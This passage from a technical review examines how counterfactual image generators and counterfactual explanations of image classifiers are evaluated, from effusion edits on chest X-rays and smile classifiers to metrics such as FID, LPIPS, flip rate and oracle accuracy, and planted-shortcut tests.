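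Entanglement appeared when each digit had its own typical colour in the training data. Editing only the digit left the colour off by 10.7 percentage points of the colour scale, compared with 1.3 for a VAE trained on independently coloured digits. When 1% of the training digits were randomly coloured, Monteiro and colleagues could resample the data until every digit appeared equally often in every colour, which reduced the error to 2.3. Without those randomly coloured digits, resampling only reduced it to 6.4, because some combinations of digit and colour never occurred.

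De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, suggest a stricter version of composition that compares making changes one after another with making them all at once. For example, adding glasses and then ageing the face should give the same picture as doing both together.

*Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024) compared VAEs, GANs and hierarchical VAEs on images of digits, faces and brain scans. The hierarchical VAE, which stores latent codes at several levels of detail, did best on most measures. On brain scans, its null edits had an LPIPS distance of 0.10 from the originals, against 0.31 for the plain VAE and 0.27 for the GAN. The VAE blurred the scans, while the GAN kept them sharp but distorted the grey and white matter. In one example, the edit should have shrunk the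 fluid-filled ventricles, but the VAE left them unchanged and the GAN enlarged them.

Melistas and colleagues left out reversibility because some edits cannot be undone. A shaved face, for instance, no longer shows what shape the beard had. They also found pixel distance uninformative for faces. The hierarchical VAE and the plain VAE had nearly equal pixel distances on one set of faces (129 and 128), but LPIPS distances of 0.06 and 0.30.

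### Attribute amplification

The hierarchical VAE's good scores on faces depended on an extra training stage. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* introduced this stage, in which classifiers check the edited images and the generator learns from their gradients. The model's latent codes can hold so much of the original image that the decoder ignores the switch for the property. Monteiro and colleagues found a trade-off between preserving the original and making the edit when they edited faces for a smile. When the model kept all 42 levels of latent codes from the original, the null edit's distance was 3.7 and the smile oracle's F1 score, which combines missed and false detections on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.85. When it kept only eight levels, the F1 score rose to 0.93 but the distance rose to 20.9.

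A 2024 paper led by Tian Xia found that this stage can exaggerate properties that should stay the same, an effect it called attribute amplification. For example, suppose an edit adds glasses to a man's face, and a classifier for sex already gives "male" a score of 0.90. If the generator also makes the jaw squarer and the score rises to 0.99, the cross-entropy loss falls from 0.105 to 0.010. Training therefore rewards a more typically male face, although nobody requested that change. An oracle that outputs only "male" or "female" will count the man's sex as preserved, so the engineer also has to compare the oracle's scores before and after the edit.

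Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, describe a second cause, which arises in diffusion models without any extra training. Ordinary guidance multiplies the whole difference between the noise predicted with and without the list of properties by a single weight ω. Suppose that at some position "glasses" contributes 0.1 to the difference and "male" contributes 0.2. With ω = 3, these become 0.3 and 0.6, so the picture becomes more strongly male although only the glasses were meant to change. Their remedy gives each group m of properties its own weight:

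$$\hat{\epsilon}=\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing)+\sum_m\omega_m\big[\epsilon(z_t,c^{(m)})-\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing)\big]$$

Here ∅ is an empty list and c^(m) contains only the properties in group m. A weight of 3 for glasses and 1 for sex gives 0.3 and 0.2. Weighting the groups separately reduced unwanted changes and made edits easier to reverse on photographs and medical images. The formula assumes that the groups are independent given the noisy image, which may not hold for correlated properties such as glasses and age. It also requires someone to list the properties and decide which should stay fixed.

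Amplification can affect the whole image when the edit should be local. Xia, Sinclair and colleagues (2025) found that guidance from a classifier or regressor can alter the rest of an X-ray when the goal is only to change something local, such as the area of the left lung. They instead use a model that outlines the structure, which ties the feedback to it (*Segmentor-guided Counterfactual Fine-Tuning for Locally Coherent and Targeted Image Synthesis*).

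### Adding fluid around the lungs

The RadCF experiments show how much a generator can change besides the concept. RadCF takes the X-ray view and the patient's sex, age and effusion status as inputs. Effusion is fluid around the lungs, and the view records whether the X-rays passed through the chest from the front or the back. To edit effusion, RadCF runs its flow to noise and back as LeapFactual does, but in one complete trip and with the effusion status reversed for the return. Xing and colleagues compared it with three other generators on NIH scans. The table shows the oracles' results after effusion was edited and the two distance scores, both in LPIPS.

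| Generator | Effusion as requested | Sex unchanged | Age error | Composition | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical VAE | 0.991 | 0.771 | 14.7 years | 0.045 | 0.246 |
| Diffusion model | 0.338 | 0.977 | 5.6 years | 0.032 | 0.058 |
| Flow on pixels | 0.497 | 0.977 | 5.8 years | 0.011 | 0.034 |
| RadCF | 0.659 | 0.968 | 5.8 years | 0.017 | 0.039 |

The hierarchical VAE has the best result in the first column, but in nearly a quarter of its edits the patient's sex no longer matched the record, and the age oracle's estimate was off by almost 15 years. The oracle is off by about 5 years on real scans, so most of that error came from the edit. If a classifier's score rose after such an edit, the engineer couldn't tell whether the classifier had responded to the fluid, to signs of age or to signs of sex.

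The diffusion model preserved sex and age well, but only a third of its edits showed the requested effusion status, so it may have changed the images very little. RadCF gives the best compromise, because it produced the requested status about twice as often and preserved the other properties almost as well. But an effect averaged over all its edits would still be too small, because the oracle did not detect the requested change in effusion in a third of them.

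When the hierarchical VAE edited age, its reversibility score was 0.000 (lower is better), and each of the other recorded properties stayed the same in at least 95.8% of cases. But its edited scans missed the requested age by 22.5 years on average, compared with 9.4 years for RadCF and 24.1 years for a version of RadCF trained on only 0.1% of the NIH scans. The hierarchical VAE seems to have barely changed the apparent age, which would also explain why its edits were so easy to reverse.

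### Oracles with the generator's blind spots

Effectiveness depends on the oracles, and an oracle trained on the same data as the generator can make the same mistake. Patients with severe effusion are often too ill to stand, so radiographers scan them lying down, from the front, which makes the heart look larger. If nearly all scans with effusion came from such patients, a generator could learn to enlarge the heart when a user requests effusion, and an oracle could learn to label a large heart "effusion". Effectiveness would then be nearly perfect even if the generator added no fluid. Xing and colleagues guarded against this by training separate effusion oracles for the two views.

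Monteiro and colleagues used coloured digits to measure how much a known correlation reduces oracle accuracy. Oracles trained on data where colour was correlated with the digit recognised 90.7% of digits, compared with 99.2% for oracles trained on independent colours. Resampling the training data raised the lower figure to 96.7%. The ranking of the generators barely changed, so comparisons between generators were more trustworthy than any single effectiveness score.

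Oracles also fail on rare properties. For faces, Melistas and colleagues found F1 scores below 0.06 for baldness after each of the three generators edited age or beard, probably because few people in the training data were bald. A score this low may be due to the oracle as much as the generator.

Xing and colleagues rescored the effusion edits with six public models they had not trained. The hierarchical VAE's success rate fell from 0.991 to between 0.63 and 0.77, and RadCF's fell from 0.659 to between 0.32 and 0.47, depending on the model. The hierarchical VAE scored higher than RadCF under all six models, although the paper says RadCF stayed at the top. That lead came from the extra training stage, which used five fixed classifiers. Without it, the hierarchical VAE reached at most 0.44.

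RadCF had no such stage, so training against classifiers cannot explain the whole drop. Some of it comes from the oracles' own errors. The six models detect only 68% to 88% of effusions in real scans, so even flawless edits would score well below 1. The 0.991 score is suspicious because the oracles that produced it are also imperfect on real scans, where they rank a random scan with effusion above a random one without it 81% to 86% of the time. The hierarchical VAE's edits may exaggerate the fluid or contain patterns that such networks respond to. Either way, they would overstate how strongly an audited classifier responds to a typical effusion.

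### Properties that nobody recorded

All these scores cover only properties recorded in the data. Suppose a hospital scans its sickest patients with a portable scanner that produces slightly grainy images, and no one has recorded which scanner took which scan. A generator trained on these scans may add grain along with fluid. If the classifier responds only to the grain, its score will rise and the engineer will attribute the rise to the fluid. The null and reversed edits will look fine, and the oracles will show that effusion changed while age, sex and view did not. A second generator trained on the same scans may add the same grain.

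Use of the portable scanner and the illness share an unrecorded cause, the severity of the patient's condition. Most of these generators rest on the assumption that there is no such confounding. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption from the images and labels alone, and that real data probably violate it. Their counterfactuals therefore show what the fitted model implies, which may differ from how the patient's scan would really have looked.

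A related problem is that the noise a generator infers from a scan may contain information about the recorded properties, in which case traces of the old values will return in the edited image. This can be partly tested. Xing and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the properties from the noise of a version of RadCF whose autoencoder they had not adapted. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes reached 0.97 for view, 0.76 for sex and 0.57 for effusion.

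Training such a probe requires a record of which scanner took each image. If there is no record and the engineer suspects grain, she can add it to scans of healthy patients without a generator and check whether the score rises. If she doesn't suspect grain, she needs scans in which the scanner is not correlated with the illness, for example from a hospital that uses the same machine for everyone.

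## Measuring validity, minimality and realism

Composition, reversibility and effectiveness test the generator. To compare complete methods, researchers score the counterfactual images for validity, minimality and realism. As with the generator tests, these scores must be considered together, because a method can do perfectly on two of them without explaining the classifier. Returning the original image unchanged achieves perfect minimality and realism, and replacing it with a real photograph of the target class achieves perfect validity and realism.

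### Validity

The flip rate is the share of attempted edits that the classifier assigns to the target class. With more than two classes, this can differ from the share that change class at all. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) describes the flip rate as the share of edits that reach the target class, but its formula counts any change of class. An edit meant to turn a 7 into a 9 would count even if the classifier labelled the result a 4.

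Most papers compute the other scores only on edits that flipped the classifier, so a low flip rate can make a method look better than it is. DiVE's published scores did not include a flip rate. When Jeanneret and colleagues recomputed its edits for their comparison with DiME, only 44.6% flipped the smile classifier. A 100-step search raised the flip rate to 92.0%, but the share of faces that still matched the original person fell from 97.3% to 73.4%, and FID rose from 29.4 to 36.8. With these scores, DiVE no longer beats the older methods, although their flip rates may have been low too.

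The flip rate also counts adversarial examples as successes. To catch them, researchers run the edited image through a second network, and the result depends on how they trained it. An oracle classifier o learns from the true labels. A distilled copy f̂ learns to imitate the explained classifier f, like the copy that Bender and colleagues used to detect misleading flips. Their non-adversarial rate (NA) is the share of flips that carry over to the copy:

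$$\text{oracle accuracy}=\frac{\#\{o(\tilde{x})=y'\}}{\#\{\text{attempts}\}}\qquad\qquad \text{NA}=\frac{\#\{f(\tilde{x})=y'\text{ and }\hat{f}(\tilde{x})=y'\}}{\#\{f(\tilde{x})=y'\}}$$

Suppose a smile classifier responds to both the mouth and a watermark. Three edits to an unsmiling face would typically give these results:

| Edit | Explained classifier | Distilled copy | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
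| Adds a smile | Smiling | Smiling | Smiling |
| Makes the watermark bolder | Smiling | Smiling | Not smiling |
| Adds a faint pattern | Smiling | Not smiling | Not smiling |

The oracle rejects the edit that exposes the shortcut because the person still isn't smiling, so an auditor who looks only at oracle accuracy would discard the most useful image. An edit that the copy accepts but the oracle rejects is a good candidate for a shortcut.

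Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, ran the oracle check on ImageNet. For each classifier, they edited 300 photographs towards a similar class, such as cheetahs towards leopards, using a guided diffusion model with DVCE's cone projection. Every classifier except SimCLR also served as an oracle for the others. The table omits the untrained network's results as an oracle because it never agreed with the classifier being explained.

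| Explained classifier | Flip rate | Oracle accuracy, lowest to highest | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 84% | 66–76% | 0.38 | 1.87 |
| AlexNet | 99% | 32–43% | 0.32 | 1.16 |
| UNet | 99% | 36–57% | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 28–54% | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Swin | 90% | 30–64% | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| SimCLR | 45% | 7–20% | 0.34 | 3.16 |
| Untrained network | 0% | 14–23% | 0.26 | 1.18 |

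Four of the standard classifiers changed their answer at least 90% of the time, but most of the oracles accepted fewer than half of the edits. Väth and colleagues conclude that the method mostly produced adversarial examples. They argue that this shouldn't count against the method, because it shows that the classifiers rely on features that don't decide the class. Both readings are possible, and the score can't distinguish between them. The oracles' own errors also cause some of the disagreement, since AlexNet labels only 63.3% of ordinary photographs correctly and the robust network 57.9%.

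The untrained network was a control. Its edits should be meaningless because it has learned nothing, yet oracles classified up to 23% of them as the target class. This happened because the cone lets the robust classifier push the image towards the target. Without the cone, the share was 4% or less. The untrained network also had the lowest LPIPS distance in the study and an FID close to AlexNet's, so counterfactuals can score well on minimality and realism even when the flip rate is zero.

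The flip rate also depends on the target class. When Väth and colleagues chose less similar target classes, ConvNeXt's flip rate fell from 95% to 72% and Swin's from 90% to 55%.

The non-adversarial rate covers only the flips, so a method that rarely succeeds can score 100%, as ACE did on the Square images with a flip rate of 3.4%. It also favours large edits, since an image far beyond the decision boundary is likely to flip the copy's prediction too.

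Neither check shows whether the edit changed the property that the classifier mainly uses. Bender and colleagues' dominant rate addresses this for images with two competing cues. If the stronger cue decides the classifier's answer for 80% of images but changes in only 40% of the edits, the rate is 0.5. On the Square images, where the classifier had learned to use the background, DiME's rate was 0. Computing the rate requires knowing both cues in advance. The rate can exceed 1, so higher isn't always better.

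*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer criterion that doesn't rely on planted cues. The method changes one component of an image's representation at a time. A flip counts only if the edited image changes the real classifier's answer and a measurement confirms that the intended component changed. In a test on freight and passenger cars, a component automatically labelled "tracks" produced 40 such flips. The image pairs showed that it stood for a central view down a receding track rather than rails anywhere in the image. So a person still needs to look at what changed, even when a flip is verified.

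### Minimality

The simplest scores add up pixel differences. Hvilshøj and colleagues combine two of them in the elastic net distance, ‖x − x̃‖₁ + ‖x − x̃‖₂. In one of their examples, the goal is to turn a handwritten 7 into a 9, and the distance for an edit that still looks like a 7 is about a tenth of the distance for one that looks like a 9.

LPIPS compares what a pretrained network computes from the two images:

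$$\text{LPIPS}(x,\tilde{x})=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|\omega_l\odot\big(\phi_l(x)_{hw}-\phi_l(\tilde{x})_{hw}\big)\big\|_2^2$$

Here φ_l(x)_{hw} is the network's normalised response in layer l at position (h, w), H_l and W_l are the height and width of the layer's grid, and ω_l are weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. LPIPS matches human perception better than pixel distances do, but it averages over positions. A change to a small watermark therefore adds little to the distance even if it decides the classification, while an irrelevant change in lighting adds a lot.

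For faces, researchers also compare the original and the counterfactual with a face-recognition network, and count them as the same person if the cosine similarity of their features exceeds 0.5. ACE reached 100% on smiles, so this count no longer distinguished between good methods. Jeanneret and colleagues therefore report the average similarity itself. For other images, they report S³, a similar measure that uses a network trained without labels.

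Other scores measure changes in named attributes. The mean number of attributes changed (MNAC) counts how many of 40 yes-or-no attributes in CelebA an oracle labels differently after the edit. Because the labels are binary, MNAC counts a score change from 0.51 to 0.49 but not a larger one from 0.99 to 0.55.

In the DiME paper, Jeanneret and colleagues raise a more serious objection. Suppose one method reveals every correlated property that a classifier uses, and another can edit only the mouth. The second gets the better MNAC because it reveals less. They propose the correlation difference instead:

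$$\text{CD}=\sum_a\big|c_{qa}-c^{M}_{qa}\big|$$

Here c_qa is the correlation between the target attribute q and attribute a in the data's labels, and c^M_qa is the correlation between the changes that method M makes to q and a. If smiling and high cheekbones correlate at 0.7 in the labels but at 0.5 in the changes, this pair adds 0.2.

The number of attributes changed and the correlation difference can rank methods differently. On the larger CelebA faces edited for a smile, ACE with absolute distance changed 1.56 attributes on average and DiME 2.63, but DiME had the better correlation difference, 1.82 against 2.61. The correlation difference is also flawed because it compares the edits with the data, not with the classifier. If a classifier has learned to ignore cheekbones, the most accurate edits would leave them unchanged and score worse.

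Hvilshøj and colleagues' Label Variation Score measures, for each label, the average divergence between a separate classifier's outputs before and after the edit. They tested it on images of digits where ten pixels in the corner determine the label and the digit is irrelevant. A method based on an invertible network scored high on the corner label and zero on the digit, as it should. Two gradient-based methods also altered the digits. On real photographs, a person still has to decide which labels may change together, such as make-up and lipstick.

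Sparsity, as Bender and colleagues define it, measures how far one property dominates the edit:

$$\text{sparsity}=1-\frac{\text{avg}(|\Delta|)}{\max(|\Delta|)}$$

Δ lists the changes in an oracle's outputs, and the average excludes the largest change. If an edit changes the smile output by 4 and four others by 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, the sparsity is 1 − 0.5/4 = 0.875. Multiplying every change by ten gives the same sparsity, so the score measures how concentrated the changes are in one output, not how large they are. It also misses changes that the oracle's outputs don't capture. For instance, SCE's edit that outlines a face in black may barely change the outputs for CelebA's attributes.

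### Realism

FID passes two sets of images through a network, usually Inception V3, and compares the means μ and covariances Σ of its features:

$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|_2^2+\text{tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\sqrt{\Sigma_1\Sigma_2}\big)$$

With a single feature, the FID is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the originals have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the edited images have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, the FID is 1 + 1 = 2.

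FID compares sets of images, so a generator that ignored the originals and produced unrelated realistic faces would score well. FID values also depend on the network that extracts the features and on the number of images. Väth and colleagues used 64 features, and Hvilshøj and colleagues used 256 from a network identical to the one they explained, so their values are not comparable with each other or with the usual FID values.

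*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) points out that FID also understates the differences, because edited images share most of their pixels with the originals. To compute split FID (sFID), researchers divide the originals and their edits into two halves, compare the edits of one half with the originals of the other, and average over ten random splits.

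Jeanneret and colleagues report that, without the final step that restores original pixels, ACE's FID on the larger smiling-face images worsened from 3.21 to 26.1 and its sFID from 20.2 to 36.8. Both scores would then have been worse than DiME's.

IM1 and IM2 use autoencoders that researchers train for the purpose, one on each class and one on all the data:

$$\text{IM1}=\frac{\|\tilde{x}-AE_q(\tilde{x})\|_2^2}{\|\tilde{x}-AE_p(\tilde{x})\|_2^2+\epsilon}\qquad\qquad \text{IM2}=\frac{\|AE_q(\tilde{x})-AE(\tilde{x})\|_2^2}{\|\tilde{x}\|_1+\epsilon}$$

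Here p is the original class and q is the target class, and lower values of IM1 and IM2 are better. IM1 is low when the target-class autoencoder reconstructs the edited image better than the original-class autoencoder does. IM2 is low when the target-class autoencoder and the autoencoder trained on all classes reconstruct the edited image similarly.

Hvilshøj and colleagues found examples where IM1 and IM2, for which lower is better, give misleading scores. They edited a handwritten 1 into a 7 and into a 0. The results looked equally realistic, but the 7 had half the IM1 of the 0. They suspect the 7 was easier to reconstruct because it has fewer white pixels. An almost black image also scored better on IM2 than a legible 8, because it contains almost nothing to reconstruct.

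IM2 also depends on how researchers scale the pixels. For the same edits, one method's score (times 100) was 0.53 with pixel values between −0.5 and 0.5, and 1.94 with values between 0 and 1. Hvilshøj and colleagues think this helps explain why the IM2 scores published in two papers differ by about a factor of ten.

### Tiny changes with good scores

To see how the scores behave together, Hvilshøj and colleagues applied them to three methods. The first is Wachter and colleagues' gradient search on pixels. The second, a prototype search, also changes pixels but is drawn towards typical examples of the target class. The third edits the internal code of an invertible network, which produces larger and more natural changes. Because the third method explains that network and the other two explain a different classifier, the results compare the scores more reliably than the methods. Lower is better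 in every column except the last.

| Images | Method | Pixel distance | FID | IM1 | IM2 × 100 | Oracle agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Pixel search | 16.1 | 50.2 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 73.4% |
| Digits | Prototype search | 42.8 | 308.4 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 37.7% |
| Digits | Invertible network | 99.2 | 90.7 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 93.1% |
| Faces | Pixel search | 147.0 | 205.6 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 82.8% |
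| Faces | Prototype search | 344.0 | 484.1 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 32.8% |
| Faces | Invertible network | 684.3 | 98.4 | 1.03 | 0.53 | 89.9% |

On digits, the pixel search had the best FID even though a person could hardly tell which digit its edits were meant to show. Hvilshøj and colleagues suggest that the feature network filters out such faint changes, or that the changes don't affect the averages. On faces, the realistic edits had better FID, but IM1 and IM2 were nearly the same for all three methods and slightly better for the pixel search.

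Hvilshøj and colleagues recommend the oracle because it ranked the methods sensibly on both datasets. But it accepted 82.8% of the pixel search's faces, so either faint patterns transferred to it or some of the changes were more meaningful than they looked. The oracle is also unstable. When the researchers rescaled the same digit edits and trained a new oracle to match, its agreement with the pixel search fell from 73.4% to 48.3%. They conclude that a realism score such as FID should be reported with a validity score that uses other classifiers.

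Väth and colleagues reached a similar position by cutting a longer list of metrics to four: flip rate, oracle accuracy, LPIPS and FID. They dropped the share of edits that stay in the original class, because any well-tuned method moves images out of that class, and pixel distances, because these match human perception poorly. They also rejected Hvilshøj and colleagues' oracle score, which counts how often the two classifiers agree on any class, so a failed edit counts as a success if both still label it a cheetah. This objection doesn't apply to the score as Hvilshøj and colleagues use it, because they leave out failed edits. Väth and colleagues kept FID because it was the only realism score on the list. They didn't measure diversity because that would have meant repeating 92,400 generations several times, which their hardware couldn't handle.

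### Four methods on six classifiers

None of these scores measures whether an explanation is correct. Testing that requires images for which the correct explanation is known, and Bender and colleagues include some in their comparison of SCE with ACE, DiME and FastDiME. Besides the smiling faces with the copyright-like tag, they used tissue images in which all the malignant samples came from one hospital. They measure diversity as one minus the cosine similarity between the attribute changes of two counterfactuals for the same original. The "both" column multiplies the flip rate by the non-adversarial rate to give the share of all originals with a flip that carried over to the copy.

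| Images | Method | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Both | Sparsity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | ACE | 99.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 | 78.9 | 19.2 |
| Smile | DiME | 100 | 91.0 | 91.0 | 73.0 | 42.4 |
| Smile | FastDiME | 100 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 70.7 | 38.8 |
| Smile | SCE | 81.0 | 92.6 | 75.0 | 76.3 | 72.9 |
| Smile with tag | ACE | 34.0 | 55.9 | 19.0 | 29.3 | 1.8 |
| Smile with tag | DiME | 88.5 | 12.4 | 11.0 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
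| Smile with tag | FastDiME | 57.5 | 14.8 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| Smile with tag | SCE | 94.0 | 100 | 94.0 | 72.5 | 30.9 |
| Tissue | ACE | 56.5 | 29.2 | 16.5 | 55.0 | 18.6 |
| Tissue | DiME | 93.0 | 44.6 | 41.5 | 45.9 | 8.3 |
| Tissue | FastDiME | 77.5 | 60.0 | 46.5 | 55.2 | 8.2 |
| Tissue | SCE | 53.0 | 100 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 33.6 |

On tagged faces, DiME had a flip rate of 88.5%, but only 11 of every 100 originals had a flip that survived in the copy. Its sparsity of 4.3 means that the edits changed the measured properties by nearly equal amounts. By flip rate alone, DiME would rank first on the tissue images and close behind SCE on the tagged faces.

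SCE's advantage depends on the classifier. On ordinary smiles it comes last in the "both" column because it flips fewer images. On tagged faces, with a vision transformer in place of the ResNet, 66.5% of SCE's edits flipped the class and 63.9% of those flips carried over. That amounts to 42.5% of all originals, compared with 14.0% for DiME. FastDiME changed the dominant cue on the original tagged faces slightly more often than SCE (86.6% against 81.7%), although few of its flips survived.

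How diverse the counterfactuals appear also depends on the measure. DiME's repeated runs varied far more than DiVE's by LPIPS, but on the tagged faces, DiME's two counterfactuals for each image changed the measured properties in nearly the same direction.

### How the aims conflict

As an edit gets smaller, it tends to become more like an adversarial one. In Väth and colleagues' results, avoiding this meant changing the image more. The oracles accepted the robust classifier's edits in two to three quarters of their verdicts, but those edits were also further from the originals than any other classifier's, with an LPIPS of 0.38.

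A more realistic generator may hide the classifier's odd cues. In an extreme case from the StylEx experiments, the generator drew only healthy retinas. FID wouldn't have revealed the problem, since healthy retinas are realistic. Removing the generator doesn't work either, because most flips found without one on the Square images didn't carry over to the copy.

A surer flip changes more of the picture. Jeanneret and colleagues measured this when they varied how much noise TIME adds and how strongly it steers, on 1,000 faces and a smile classifier:

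| Noise steps | Guidance weight | Flip rate | Face similarity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3 | 30.1% | 0.896 | 35.3 |
| 25 | 5 | 50.1% | 0.823 | 27.4 |
| 30 | 4 | 74.0% | 0.771 | 22.5 |
| 35 | 3 | 87.1% | 0.723 | 21.7 |
| 35 | 5 | 95.0% | 0.631 | 27.5 |

In all nine settings that Jeanneret and colleagues tried, a higher flip rate came with a lower similarity. FID improves at first as the flip rate rises, but probably only because more successful edits make a larger sample. They warn against comparing FIDs when flip rates differ this much.

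Plotting flip rate against similarity for these settings traces a frontier, a curve on which neither score can improve without the other getting worse. Each method has its own curve, but most papers publish only one point per method. If method A flips 95% of images with a similarity of 0.63 and method B flips 74% with 0.77, either could have the better curve. A fair comparison would tune both to the same flip rate and count only flips that carry over to a separately trained copy of the classifier. Otherwise adversarial examples would score well, because they combine a high flip rate with near-perfect similarity.

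### Fidelity, understandability and sufficiency

Bender and colleagues think researchers have been optimising the wrong things. They take their aims from Swartout and Moore, who in 1993 listed what explanations of expert systems should achieve. Fidelity means that the explanation describes what the model does, which matters because a misleading explanation is worse than none. For a counterfactual, this requires a plausible change to which the classifier responds strongly, not just any change that crosses the decision boundary. Understandability means that the counterfactual changes only a few properties that people can name. Sufficiency means that the explanation contains enough to act on, which usually takes several different counterfactuals because a classifier may have more than one flaw.

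These aims lead them to prefer revealing images to realistic ones, and one clear change to the smallest one. In their 2026 paper, Bender and colleagues go further and report no FID, LPIPS or distance scores. They argue that distance scores reward many small, scattered changes, and that FID is computed over a set of images although each explanation concerns a single image. They still report sparsity, oracle measures and the non-adversarial rate, along with how much a classifier improves when retrained on the counterfactuals.

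The shift towards fidelity is justified, because flip rates and FID are poor predictors of whether a method finds a planted tag. The proposed scores are harder to accept as neutral. SCE has a component built for each of them, with smoothing for the non-adversarial rate, repainting for sparsity and locks for diversity. Its lead on these scores is therefore partly by design. Sparsity and diversity also require a list of measurable properties. CelebA has 40 and the Square images have four, but a new kind of scan may have none. Dropping the distance scores also removes a useful check, since an edit could replace the whole background and still have perfect sparsity if no attribute on the list describes backgrounds.

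It also isn't clear that people judge explanations by these criteria. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals for accuracy, plausibility, satisfaction and similar qualities. The ratings generally correlated weakly with seven automatic scores, including sparsity, distance, diversity and an oracle score, and the correlations varied between datasets. Using more scores together to predict the ratings often made the predictions worse. The study used tabular data on mushrooms, obesity and heart disease instead of images, and with 25 to 30 explanations per dataset it could reliably detect only strong correlations.

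Bender and colleagues also distrust human ratings, because people may prefer an explanation that matches what they expected, such as a wider smile, over one that reveals a copyright tag. They replace the human with a simulated user that knows the true cause, and measure how much the classifier improves. This makes the test repeatable, but the simulated user recognises the tag in every image, even when a person would find the edit faint or confusing.

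## Finding and repairing shortcuts

Outside such a simulation, an auditor starts with one edited picture and a suspicion. Suppose a search on a smile classifier returns a copy of an unsmiling face with heavier make-up, and the classifier labels the copy "smiling". The flip may be peculiar to this face, or the generator may have changed something else. To turn the picture into a claim about the classifier, the auditor takes four steps:

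1. She states the claim so that it can fail: heavier make-up raises the smile score.
2. She picks several hundred other faces, smiling and unsmiling, and has a generator add make-up where there is none and remove it where there is some.
3. She makes control edits to the same faces, such as a null edit and an unrelated change of similar size.
4. She runs the classifier on everything and compares the changes in its output.

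The face that first suggested the classifier relies on make-up must be left out of the test, because the search edited it until the predicted class changed. Suppose make-up edits change the prediction for 30% of 500 faces and control edits change it for 8%. The standard errors are about two and one percentage points respectively, so the gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

The auditor also has to choose how to summarise the changes. Opposite effects can cancel in a plain average, as they can in DiffEx's influence score. The average absolute change avoids this, but it is almost never 0, even for a feature the classifier ignores. Any edit changes the classifier's score a little, so the average absolute change is hard to interpret without controls.

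### An early test on faces

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Bias with Generative Counterfactual Face Attribute Augmentation*, ran steps 2 and 4 on a smile classifier. They trained a GAN on CelebA faces and an encoder that maps photographs to latent codes. For each attribute, such as heavy make-up, they took 800 codes of faces with it and 800 without, and trained a linear classifier to separate most of them. The direction d at right angles to its boundary adds the attribute. They balanced smiling and unsmiling faces in both groups, so that d would not also add a smile. They then measured the average change in the smile score f over random codes z:

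$$S_f(d)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[f(G(z+d))-f(G(z))\big]$$

They also counted how often the answer flipped, separately for each direction.

The classifier was right on 89.3% of real photographs. It wrongly predicted a smile for 19.0% of the unsmiling faces with heavy make-up and 12.3% of those without. The two groups may differ in other ways, so this gap alone doesn't show that make-up caused the errors. The edits changed attributes such as make-up, apparent age and hair colour while leaving the mouth nearly the same, and the classifier's prediction still flipped on some faces. The score changed roughly in proportion to the length of the step along d, and most for faces near the decision boundary.

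Both images in each pair came from the GAN, so reconstruction loss could not distort the difference between them, but the result strictly holds only for generated faces. Some edits were also entangled, so that adding make-up sometimes changed the hair or removed a beard. Denton and colleagues call for human raters to check which changes people see. They chose not to edit CelebA's "male" attribute, because doing so would treat gender as binary and visible in a face.

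*Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) adds a structural causal model of the attributes and tests an attractiveness classifier. The classifier was biased with respect to pale skin but not wearing a necklace.

### Planting a shortcut on purpose

Nobody knows how much the smile classifier should have responded to make-up, so the face study can't show whether the measured effects were right. Weng and colleagues therefore trained classifiers on data in which they controlled the shortcut. For one task, they built three training sets in which 50%, 75% or 100% of the patients with an enlarged heart had a pacemaker. The 50% set was balanced, so a pacemaker carried no information about the disease.

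They then used FastDiME, their fast diffusion method, to add or remove the feature in a balanced set of test images. A separate classifier that recognises pacemakers guided the edits, so the audited classifier played no part in making the images. The table shows the average absolute change in the audited classifier's score.

| Diagnosis or label | Suspect feature | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
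| Enlarged heart | Pacemaker | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Collapsed lung | Chest drain | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Malignant skin lesion | Ruler marks | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Age | Smile | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The change grows with the planted link in every row, as it should, but it isn't zero in the 50% column. For pacemakers, the edits there moved scores by about 0.12 in both directions, with average signed changes of only −0.01 and −0.02. The 0.15 in the next column is hard to distinguish from this background. The signed change is clearer, since removing a pacemaker at 75% lowered the score by 0.14 on average. An auditor who has only one classifier can't compare it with a version trained on balanced data, and needs control edits to measure the background.

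The experiment also shows why an ordinary test set can miss a shortcut. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The heart classifier trained on the 100% set had an AUC of 0.98 on test images with the same link and 0.58 on balanced ones. Weng and colleagues point out that a balanced test set would still not identify the cause, since pacemakers might tend to appear with text markers on the scan. Editing only the pacemaker avoids this problem and needs no diagnoses for the new images.

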